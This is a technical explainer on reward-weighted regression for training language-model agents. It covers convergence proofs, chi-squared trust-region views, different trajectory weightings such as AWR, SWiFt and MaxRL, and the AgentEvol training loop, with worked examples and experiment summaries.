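$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,r(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\,] = \sum_s d(s)\,V(s) \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

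where d(s) is the average number of times that the old policy visits s in an attempt. The fractions in the inner sum are the action probabilities of q, and the sum is largest when π equals them. If the policy can set its probabilities separately in every state, the best fit is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Štrupl and colleagues prove that this formula is the exact solution to each round of reward-weighted regression. The policy changes, but the environment's response to any given action follows the same distribution as before. For the main server, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.45 = 2/3.

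It also limits how fast a policy can change. With rewards of at most 1, Q(s, a) is at most 1, so no action can become more than 1/V(s) times as likely in one update. In the server example, this factor is 2.2.

### Why an exact update never makes the policy worse

The proof by Štrupl and colleagues starts with an agent that chooses one action with the new policy and then goes back to the old one. Its expected reward from state s is

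$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) = \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)} = V(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}(Q(s,a))}{V(s)}.$$

This is the variance formula again, with Q in place of the reward. Q already averages over everything the environment might do next, so its variance comes only from differences between the agent's actions. A variance cannot be negative, so one action from the new policy is, on average, at least as good as one from the old policy.

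The rest of the proof extends this to the whole episode. In the next state, choosing an action with the new policy is again at least as good as choosing one with the old policy. Using the new policy for two actions before returning to the old one is therefore at least as good as using it for one, using it for three is at least as good as using it for two, and so on to the end of the episode. So the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as the old policy's from every state, and it is strictly higher from any state where the old policy might take actions with different Q values.

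Improvements on successive turns compound. Suppose the agent must first choose between the right file name and a wrong one, and picks each half the time. The wrong name always leads to failure, so the old pass rate is 0.225. After one update, the agent always picks the right name, which doubles the pass rate to 0.45, and its better choice of server raises it further to 0.50. The total gain is 122%, while the one-action formula applied to the first turn gives 100%. For tasks with several turns, the formula gives a minimum for the total gain.

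### Relative gain and chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far a new distribution is from an old one:

$$\chi^2(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi_{\text{new}}(a)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a))^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

In the server example, both probabilities start at 0.5 and change by 1/6, so the divergence is 2 × (1/6)²/0.5 = 0.111. The pass rate rises from 0.45 to 0.50, a relative gain of 0.05/0.45 = 0.111.

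For any single choice, the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies equals the gain divided by V. The divergence is the variance of the ratio π_new/π_old under the old policy, and the update makes this ratio equal to Q/V, so the divergence is Var(Q)/V². Dividing the gain in the one-action formula by V gives the same expression. Russo calls Var(Q)/V² the *action-influence* and proves that it equals the divergence and the relative gain in every state, if the gain counts only one new action. The result is for rewards of 0 or 1, but it extends to partial credit if one treats a reward of 0.5 as a 50% chance of success.

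Russo also shows that the update solves a *trust-region problem*. Methods of this kind, such as trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), look for the policy with the highest estimated improvement within a set distance of the old one. For the reward-weighted update, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^{+}(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \sum_s d^{+}(s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^2}.$$

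A is the advantage, and d⁺(s) is the average number of visits to s in successful attempts. The divergence and the variance are those of the action probabilities in state s. The server example has only one state, where the limit of 1/9 allows any policy that picks the main server between one third and two thirds of the time. The best of these policies picks it two thirds of the time, as the update does.

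In TRPO the developer chooses the limit, whereas here the old policy's successes and failures determine it. The chi-squared divergence also restricts increases in the probability of rare actions much more tightly. If an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows it to rise to about 1%, while a limit of 1 on KL(π_new‖π_old) allows about 16%. This restriction makes an exact update safe, but a rare, excellent action then takes many rounds to become common.

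Russo proposes using the divergence to predict the improvement before running the new policy. A developer would compare the two models' probabilities along successful trajectories set aside from training, which requires no new attempts. The equality holds for the exact update, but a network that memorises a few lucky trajectories can also move far from the old policy without improving. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

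### Repeating the update

Each update in the server example multiplies the odds of choosing the main server by 0.6/0.3 = 2. Its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and the pass rate rises from 0.45 to 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57, approaching 0.60. Štrupl and colleagues analyse a choice with the same two-to-one ratio and show that the remaining gap roughly halves with each update in the long run. The better action reaches a probability of 99% after seven updates. The success rates of Russo's two slot machines are almost equal, so the odds grow by only 2% per update and the same change takes 230 updates.

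Štrupl and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge to an optimal policy, on these assumptions:

- Every action in every state earns a positive reward.
- The initial policy gives every action some probability in every state.
- Later rewards count for less, through a discount factor below 1.
- Each update uses the exact values of Q and V, with no sampling error.
- The policy can set its probabilities separately in every state, with no function approximation (such as a neural network).

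In the proof, values never fall and cannot exceed a fixed maximum, so they converge. After n updates, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is their initial ratio multiplied by the n ratios of their Q values. If an action remains worse than the best one in the limit, its probability relative to the best action's shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor each update and goes to zero. The limiting policy therefore chooses only the best actions according to its own values, which makes it optimal. In a demonstration on a small four-room maze, the method converged smoothly to the optimum, averaged over 100 random initial policies.

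The first assumption seems to fit agents poorly, since they usually receive no reward until the end of a task and often none even then. Adding a constant to every reward makes them all positive but slows learning. If 1 were added to the reward for each server's outcomes, the ratio between the two Q values would fall from 2 to 1.6/1.3 = 1.23, and reaching 99% would take 23 updates instead of seven.

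*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* removes the need for this with a theorem that allows zero rewards and no discounting, provided that episodes end and the initial policy has some chance of a reward from every state. A cap on the number of turns ensures that episodes end. A state with no chance of a reward, such as the one after an agent has irreversibly bought the wrong product, can be treated as the end of the episode, and the policy does not improve there. A language model gives every token a positive probability, however small, so the assumption about the initial policy holds at least formally.

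It is less clear how many updates this takes. Štrupl and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, the gap eventually shrinks by a constant factor per update, but they don't show when this begins. The later paper gives explicit upper limits on the number of updates needed to get within ε of the optimum. For a single choice, the limit grows in proportion to log(1/ε). For longer tasks with discounting, it grows as a power of 1/ε, and the power can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an initial policy whose best action is worth at least 0.5 in every state, the paper's simplest formula gives a power of about 98. Real training may be far faster than this worst-case limit, but the theorem doesn't give developers a useful estimate of how many rounds to run.

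### Applying the theorem to a language-model agent

Real training uses a limited number of attempts. Suppose a developer fits the choice of server to eight attempts. In about 18% of such batches, the mirror has more successes than the main server by chance, so the fitted policy is worse than the old one. In about 5%, the mirror has all the successes. A complete fit then stops choosing the main server, and later rounds cannot correct this because they contain no attempts with it. With 100 attempts, the chance of a worse policy falls to about 1%. Russo warns that the method does not force the agent to explore, so progress could stall if the policy collapses in this way. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* leaves open how many samples are needed.

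When states share parameters, the guarantee no longer covers every state. The bounds in the previous section still ensure that a better fit to q raises the average reward, even if the network cannot represent the improved policy, and Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this for action probabilities. Suppose a model cannot tell two equally common tasks apart, and on both it uses the main server half the time and the mirror half the time. On the first task, the main server works 90% of the time and the mirror never works. On the second, the mirror works 30% of the time and the main server never works.

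| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the main server | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pass rate on the first task | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Pass rate on the second task | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Average pass rate | 0.30 | 0.375 |

The average rises by a quarter while the pass rate on the harder task halves. This happens because the factor d(s)V(s) in the objective gives more weight to states that the agent visits often and usually succeeds from. The proof of convergence to a global optimum also no longer applies, and Štrupl and colleagues expect a local optimum to be the best possible result with function approximation.

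Russo bounds the damage from an imperfect fit. In a deterministic environment, the trained policy's pass rate differs from that of the exact update by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the trained policy's extra loss compared with the exact one, summed over a whole successful trajectory. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.05, Δ must be at most 0.005. For a trajectory with 1,000 agent tokens, that is an average extra loss of 0.000005 per token, a very demanding standard. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

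The assumption about states seems easier to satisfy. The proofs require the environment's next reply to depend only on the current state and action, which holds if the state is the full history. Russo notes that transformers, the type of network behind language models, make it practical to use full histories as states. However, two attempts at the same task usually diverge within a few turns, so almost every history is unique. The data then contain only one action and one final reward for each history, and that reward is a very noisy estimate of Q. Improvement therefore depends on the network generalising between similar histories, which the theorem excludes.

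An agent may also lose part of its state when its software drops or summarises old turns to save space. Two situations that require different actions can then look identical to the model, so it has to use the same probabilities for both, as with the two server tasks.

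## Choosing the weights

So far, the weight of each trajectory has been its reward. The projection argument works just as well for any weight w(τ) that is never negative and sometimes positive. Maximising the average of w(τ) log π(τ) over the old policy's trajectories moves the model towards

$$q_w(\tau) = \frac{w(\tau)\,p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,w(\tau)\,]}.$$

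The weight a developer picks therefore determines the target. The table shows the targets for the shopping example, where trajectories A, B and C earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the old policy produces them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The advantage of a whole trajectory is its reward minus the old policy's average reward of 0.25.

| Weight | Weights of A, B, C | Target probabilities | Expected reward of target |
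|---|---|---|---|
| Success filter (reward of 1 only) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Raw reward | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.70 |
| Standardised reward | 2.24, 0.75, −0.75 | none | none |
| Advantage, negatives dropped | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75 |
| exp(A/β), β = 1 | 2.12, 1.28, 0.78 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.44 | 0.38 |
| exp(A/β), β = 0.25 | 20.1, 2.72, 0.37 | 0.66, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.79 |

The success filter has the best target here, but it keeps only a tenth of the attempts for training. If the agent never got further than B, the filter would leave nothing to train on, while weighting by the raw reward would still favour B over giving up.

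### Adding a constant to the reward

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the target unchanged, because the number cancels, but adding the same number to every weight changes the target. Suppose an agent picks each of two actions half the time. If the actions have weights 0 and 1, the better one has probability 1 under the target. If the weights are 9 and 10, its probability is only 10/19, or about 53%, although the difference between the weights is the same.

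To see why, add a constant c to every reward in the definition of q. The new target is a mixture:

$$q_{r+c} = \frac{J}{J+c}\; q \;+\; \frac{c}{J+c}\; p_{\text{old}}, \qquad J = J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

With c = 9 and J = 0.5, the mixture is 5% improved policy and 95% old policy. The training objective splits in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[(r+c)\log\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,r\log\pi\,] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\pi) + \text{constant}.$$

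Adding a constant c to every weight has the same effect as penalising the new policy, with strength c, for moving away from the old one. It trains the agent to imitate all of its own attempts, good and bad, on top of the weighted training. A developer might want some of this to limit how far the policy moves, but it can easily happen by accident, for example when the weights are scores from a grading model that gives nearly every attempt between 7 and 9 out of 10.

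The penalty has zero gradient at π_old, so with exact averages the constant does not change the direction of the first step. With a finite sample, the constant adds noise from the first step. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that rewards between 9 and 10 scale the gradient by about 10, although rewards between 0 and 1 could carry the same information.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the lowest possible reward. Subtracting more than the lowest reward makes some weights negative.

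### Rewards relative to the average

To standardise the rewards for each task, the developer subtracts the average reward of the sampled attempts and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Rewards of 9 and 10, each earned half the time, become −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 would. Mukherjee and colleagues call their plain reward-weighted method ReFit and the standardised version SWiFt.

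Standardised weights average zero, so they cannot be normalised to give a target distribution, and the lower bound on expected reward no longer holds. Near π_old, training on these weights is still a policy-gradient step with the average reward as a baseline. Further from π_old, the objective keeps rising as the model makes a below-average attempt less likely.

Dropping the attempts with negative advantages is one way to keep the comparison with the average and still have a target. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Leftover Lunch* with a method called A-LoL. In the shopping example, the resulting target gives A and B equal probability and C zero. Compared with raw rewards, it shifts some probability from the mediocre trajectory to the good one.

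### Exponentiated advantages

The weight exp(A/β) is positive for every advantage A, so no attempt needs to be dropped. It comes from solving for the policy that improves most on the old one while staying within a given KL divergence of it. Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altun posed a version of this problem in 2010 in relative entropy policy search, and MPO uses a similar derivation. Peng, Kumar and colleagues adapted it to give AWR in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019).

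The derivation starts from an exact formula for the improvement:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

Here d_π(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, which nobody knows before running it. Peng and colleagues replace it with d(s), the old policy's visits. The approximation is good only if the two policies are close, which is why the problem includes a limit:

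$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)A(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

A Lagrange multiplier β converts the limit into a price per unit of divergence. In each state, the problem is then to maximise the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence. Define

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

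where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for A and substituting the result gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) A(s,a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z(s) does not depend on π, and the last divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*, so π\* is the solution. Projecting π\* onto the policies that the network can represent, with π\* as the first argument of the KL divergence, gives weighted likelihood with weights exp(A/β)/Z(s).

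The raw-reward update solves a similar problem, but it measures distance by chi-squared divergence, and the old policy's successes and failures determine the limit on that distance. With exponentiated advantages, the developer controls the distance through β. A large β makes all weights nearly equal, so the model stays close to π_old, while a small β concentrates the target on the best actions. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed β works well, although earlier methods adjusted it during training.

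AWR differs from its predecessors by subtracting a baseline, V(s), which is the old policy's expected reward from the state. This makes no difference in the exact solution, because using Q instead of A multiplies every action's weight in a state by exp(V(s)/β), and Z(s) cancels that factor. But AWR leaves Z(s) out of its training weights, so without the subtraction the factor would remain. With β = 0.1, an action in a state with an expected reward of 0.9 would get about 3,000 times as much weight as an action with the same advantage in a state with an expected reward of 0.1. The network would then learn almost entirely from situations the agent already handles well. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial in their experiments with simulated robots.

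When a task's only rewards are 0 and 1, exponentiating them gives the same relative weights as adding a constant. Exponentiation gives a success e^(1/β) times the weight of a failure, and adding c = 1/(e^(1/β) − 1) to the raw reward produces the same ratio. The constant c is 0.58 for β = 1 and 0.02 for β = 0.25. Exponential weighting is therefore equivalent to a success filter combined with a penalty for leaving the old policy.

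### Effective sample size

A small β improves the target but leaves fewer attempts from which to learn it. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of attempts when all weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when one attempt has nearly all the weight. Under a success filter, it is the number of successes. The table shows four attempts with advantages of −1, 0, 1 and 2.

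| β | Share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17%, 21%, 27%, 35% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0%, 0%, 2%, 98% | 1.04 |

At β = 0.25, the model essentially copies one attempt, including any mistakes in it. Very large weights can also make the gradient explode, so Peng and colleagues cap them. Capping the weights in the last row at 20 would raise the effective sample size to 2.1 but also give the two best attempts the same weight.

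When the weights are raw rewards, the effective sample size shrinks by the same factor as the expected reward grows. The target's expected reward is E[r²]/J, which is E[r²]/J² times the old policy's, and in a large sample N/N_eff equals the same ratio. In the shopping example, the expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.70, a factor of 2.8, so every 100 attempts count as only 36. For an agent with a pass rate of 10%, the target has ten times the expected reward, but only 10 of every 100 attempts are useful. Getting both a large improvement and a large effective sample requires more sampling.

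### When the weights favour gambles

Raw rewards weight each action by its average reward, but other weights can favor risky actions even when their average reward is lower. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 4 with probability 20% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.8, so the sure reward is better.

| Weight | Average weight, sure reward | Average weight, gamble | Target probability of gambling |
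|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| exp(reward) | 2.72 | 11.72 | 81% |
| Advantage, negatives dropped | 0.1 | 0.62 | 86% |
| exp(expected reward) | 2.72 | 2.23 | 45% |

Exponentiating the sampled rewards gives the rare payout of 4 a weight of e⁴, or about 55, which outweighs all the failures. Dropping negative advantages removes the gamble's losses from the data, as filtering did in the earlier gamble. Repeated training with either weighting would lead the agent to gamble every time and earn 0.8 on average instead of 1.

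Štrupl and colleagues give a similar counterexample, with a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a one-in-three chance of 2, and the weight 3^r. The gamble has a lower expected reward (2/3) but a higher average weight, 11/3 compared with 3 for the sure reward. This disproves a claim in Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper that a class of increasing transformations of the reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues therefore allow only linear transformations in their convergence proof.

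The last row of the table shows that the exponential is harmless when it applies to an action's expected reward. The derivation of AWR uses expected values, but a training run has only sampled ones. To reduce noise, Peng and colleagues estimate an action's outcome by blending observed rewards with a value network's predictions, which should also reduce the bias towards gambles. This bias can affect language-model agents even in a deterministic environment, because the result of an early action can vary with the agent's own later choices. It does not arise when rewards are only 0 or 1, because exponentiating them is then the same as a linear transformation.

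### How weights divide effort among tasks

An agent usually trains on many tasks at once, and the weights also determine how much each task counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse this for rewards of 0 and 1. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a weight, and the model takes one supervised step before sampling again. They show that common weighting rules each raise the average across tasks of some increasing function h of the pass rate p. The slope of h at a task's pass rate multiplies the gradient of that pass rate.

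| Rule | h(p) | Multiplier | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over successes | close to log p | close to 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

Averaging over successes gives more weight to hard tasks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to both hard tasks and tasks the agent almost always passes. SWiFt also divides by the standard deviation, so it tends to do the same at the start of training.

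The logarithm appears because the average of ∇log π(τ) over successful trajectories is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. With N attempts, however, the agent fails every time with probability (1 − p)^N, and the task then contributes nothing. The expected step is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

For a task with a pass rate of 1%, the multiplier is 15 with 16 attempts and 72 with 128 attempts, compared with 100 for the exact logarithm. Ordinarily, more attempts only reduce the noise in the gradient. Here they also change the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* writes the same step as a sum,

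$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k,$$

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

The paper's algorithm, MaxRL, gives each attempt the weight (r − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ is the average reward of the attempts at that task, and skips tasks with no successes. Dividing by r̄ produces the logarithmic objective, and subtracting r̄ reduces noise. Failed attempts get a weight of −1, so MaxRL is a policy-gradient method. It samples new attempts as the policy changes. The experiments mainly compared it with GRPO and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that targets the plain pass rate.

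In one experiment, a network with about 3 million parameters was trained on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. In another experiment, a language model with 360 million parameters was trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, but overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

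The largest tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. Its advantage was larger when the models could make many attempts and a perfect checker picked out a correct one. In that setting, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result. It also beat both the untrained model and GRPO on pass@k in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO's pass@k declined at large k, which suggests that GRPO had narrowed the range of solutions the model would try.

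Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other function, to the plain pass rate. On a single task, the same policy maximises every increasing function h of the pass rate. On many tasks, a sufficiently flexible policy can solve them all, which makes it optimal under every choice of h. They also reject the argument that the logarithm is natural because supervised learning uses it, since a task with many correct answers has no single label whose likelihood one could maximise.

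Their argument concerns the end point of training, but real training usually stops long before that. The MaxRL results show that how training gets there also matters, at least in mazes and mathematics. If a policy can't solve every task, even the end points differ. In the earlier example, the model can't tell two tasks apart, and only the main server works on the first and only the mirror on the second. The highest average pass rate is 0.45, which the agent gets by always using the main server and failing the second task. The logarithmic objective is highest when the agent uses each server half the time, which gives pass rates of 0.45 and 0.15 and an average of only 0.30. Which is better depends on whether the developer wants as many successes as possible or at least some on every task.

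The plain pass rate and its logarithm are two points on a continuous scale. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) uses the multiplier p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives the pass rate, γ = 1 gives the logarithm and larger values favour hard tasks even more. If an agent succeeds once in 16 attempts, the gradient from that success is multiplied by 1/16 when γ = 0, 1 when γ = 1 and 8.5 when γ = 2. The variance grows with the square of this factor, so a high γ makes training depend heavily on a few lucky successes.

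Zheng argues that the best γ depends on this noise, on how easily each task's pass rate changes and on how the developer will measure success. A fair comparison of γ values also has to use steps of equal length, because a larger γ makes the steps bigger and could look better for that reason alone. Zheng's argument is mathematical, but it gives a good reason not to assume that γ = 1 is always best. MaxRL covers only rewards of 0 and 1 and leaves tasks with several turns to future work.

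### Experiments with graded weights

A filter treats an excellent attempt the same as one that barely passes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether distinguishing between them helps, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions in three-step conversations. A simulated user asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think more deeply, then asked for a final answer. The model attempted each task three times, and GPT-4o scored each conversation. ReFit and SWiFt used these scores as weights. The filtering method, STaR-GATE, trained only on the highest-scoring conversations from the same data.

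Twelve experiments compared seven methods on six datasets, each with and without explicit reasoning. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven experiments and was among the top two methods in ten. ReFit was among the top two in nine. The table shows the accuracy with explicit reasoning.

| Dataset | Untrained | Filter | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 37.7% | 69.9% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
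| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.7% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 36.3% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| SciQA (science) | 49.6% | 81.9% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 20.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| MathDial (mathematics) | 0% | 4.7% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

SWiFt beat the filter on all six datasets, by 3 to 15 points. The standard errors for the trained models are between 1 and 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Without explicit reasoning, SWiFt's advantage was smaller, and the filter scored higher on ARC (79.7% against 77.8%). Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that standardising made little difference in many cases because their optimiser adapts to the scale of the gradient.

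They attribute the gains over filtering to optimising the reward directly, but some of their results fit this explanation poorly. On CoSQL with reasoning, the untrained model's conversations had an average reward of 5.65 out of 10, higher than SWiFt's 4.87 and ReFit's 4.91. On MathDial, the model trained with filtering had the highest reward but the lowest accuracy of the three trained models in the table.

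Reweighting also cannot easily account for the size of the gains. The untrained model's average reward on ARC was about 0.65 out of a maximum of 1. If every task had this average, raw reward weights could make a correct conversation at most about 1.5 times as likely, raising accuracy from 38% to no more than 58%. ReFit reached 79%. Some of the rise probably comes from changes that most fine-tuning would produce, such as a more consistent answer format.

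Baheti and colleagues compared raw rewards with advantages. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 143,000 conversations with an assistant, treating each response as a single action. A reward model scored the responses, and a small network on top of the original model estimated the average reward for each prompt. The responses came from an existing dataset, so the model was imitating others' better responses rather than its own.

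| Training | Average test reward |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.7 |
| Plain likelihood | 51.9 |
| Raw reward weights | 54.8 |
| Advantage weights, negatives dropped | 56.4 |
| The same, corrected for the change in policy (A-LoL) | 57.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 58.6 |
| PPO | 48.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between the rows for raw rewards and advantages, which differ by 1.6 points. The advantage-based methods did not use about a third of the responses. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, scored slightly higher, but its answers were unusually long and repetitive. PPO's responses were very short, so its low score may reflect this set-up more than the method.

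The difference was larger in a second experiment, which used replies from Reddit. The reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as fluency and safety. Training on popular replies with raw reward weights raised the average reward from 2.93 to 2.97, while advantage weights raised it to 3.15. On unpopular replies, raw reward weights raised the average from 2.87 to 2.93, and advantage weights to 3.13. Training on unpopular replies with advantage weights thus worked better than training on popular replies with raw reward weights. Advantage training discarded 48% of the unpopular replies and 36% of the popular ones.

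The benefit of subtracting the average reward can depend largely on the size of the constant that the rewards share. If most replies earn close to 3, raw rewards give them nearly equal weight, and training barely differs from plain imitation. Subtracting the average removes the constant. On tasks with rewards of 0 and 1, failures already have zero weight, so subtracting the average helps less.

### Weighted regression and learned value functions

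Calculating advantages usually requires a value function, a network that predicts the expected reward. Weighted regression is one way to turn a value function into a policy. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues compared AWR with alternatives on simulated robots and mazes. Every method learned from a fixed dataset and used the same value functions, so differences in their results came from how each one extracted a policy.

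The main alternative, DDPG+BC, follows the slope of the value function to find better actions, while a cloning term keeps the policy near the data. Over 15,488 training runs, it did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. The gap was largest for a simulated walker with varied but poor data, where DDPG+BC scored 191 and 193 with two different value functions and AWR scored 99 and 94. AWR also improved less when the value function was trained on more data.

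Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, AWR can only blend actions that appear in the data, whereas DDPG+BC can move a little beyond them. Second, AWR has a small effective sample size when β is small, and it overfitted badly on the smallest maze dataset. Third, AWR's weights are always positive, so a flexible network that sees one action per state can raise the likelihood of every action in the data, good or bad, and end up doing ordinary behavioral cloning. They advise against value-weighted cloning altogether.

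The last two explanations apply fully to language models, which are highly flexible and rarely see the same history twice. The recommended replacement, DDPG+BC, is harder to apply to them because it needs actions that can change by tiny amounts, like the force on a joint, and there is no gradient between one word and the next. A language model can, however, generate several candidate actions and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Park and colleagues also tested this approach, which scored higher than AWR in nine of the 16 settings and lower in six.

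## AgentEvol: the full training loop on agent tasks

AgentEvol trains a single agent to work in many environments, using repeated rounds of reward-weighted training. Xi and colleagues published it in 2024 together with AgentGym, a platform that gives 14 environments a common interface. Their main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat in 11 of these environments. Three were WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (SciWorld in the paper). The other eight were BabyAI (finding and moving objects in a grid of rooms), TextCraft (making Minecraft items from recipes), the text games Maze and Wordle, three sets of questions that the agent answers by calling software tools (Weather, Movie and TODOList), and BIRD, where the agent writes one database query.

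### The loop, step by step

Training starts with behavioural cloning on 6,130 expert trajectories. Before this step, Llama-2-Chat succeeds at almost none of the tasks, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. GPT-4-Turbo and crowd workers produced many of the trajectories, and Xi and colleagues kept only those that passed a check on reward or correctness. For SciWorld, Maze, Wordle and BIRD, correct solutions already existed, so GPT-4-Turbo only added the thoughts. The training data also include ordinary chat conversations, which help the model keep its general language ability.

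The cloned agent then explores, attempting about 18,500 tasks in each round, a much wider set than the experts demonstrated. WebShop, for example, has 1,000 expert trajectories but more than 6,700 training tasks. Xi and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn tasks without demonstrations, and an automatic score is much easier to obtain than a demonstration. To save computing time, the agent makes one attempt per task, choosing its words with some randomness. The environment scores each attempt, and every score below 1 becomes 0.

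Next, AgentEvol merges the successful attempts with the original expert trajectories and trains on the combined set for one pass. Training starts from the initial agent each time, rather than the latest one, to limit overfitting and drift. The notation leaves it unclear whether "initial" means Llama-2-Chat itself or the agent after cloning. The newly trained agent then collects the next round's attempts, which replace those of the previous round. Four rounds took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

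Xi and colleagues kept sampling and training separate because they expected standard reinforcement learning to need a lot of compute and be unstable on long tasks.

### Where the practice departs from the derivation

The derivation of AgentEvol as a projection onto q assumes that the model fits its own trajectories, weighted by their rewards, but the actual training differs in several ways.

Xi and colleagues set partial scores to 0 for simplicity and consistency across environments, which turns the reward weights into a success filter. However, a strict cut-off at 1 would reject every success in Maze, Wordle and BabyAI, because Maze and Wordle deduct a point per move and BabyAI gives lower rewards for slower successes. Xi and colleagues do not explain how they converted these scores.

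A single attempt per task still gives an unbiased estimate of the reward-weighted objective, but a very noisy one. A task with a pass rate of 10% has only a 10% chance of contributing to a given round, so easy tasks dominate the data. When a task does contribute, it supplies only one solution. Fitting the data completely would make the model memorise that solution, and the single pass over the data helps to prevent this.

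The expert data change the target itself. Write d for the distribution of expert trajectories and λ for their share of the merged set. Leaving aside the chat data, the model then fits

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,d.$$

The test results allow a rough estimate of λ. If the cloned agent succeeded on training tasks about as often as on test tasks, the first round produced around 9,000 successes, four fifths of them from WebShop and ALFWorld. The expert trajectories would then make up about 40% of the merged set.

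Mixing in expert data keeps the new policy close to the experts, whereas adding a constant to every reward keeps it close to the old policy. The experts' influence is as strong in the last round as in the first. The expert data protects skills that rarely appear in the agent's own successes, but it also prevents the policy from reaching q. The guarantee of improvement no longer applies directly, because a policy can get closer to q_mix while getting further from q.

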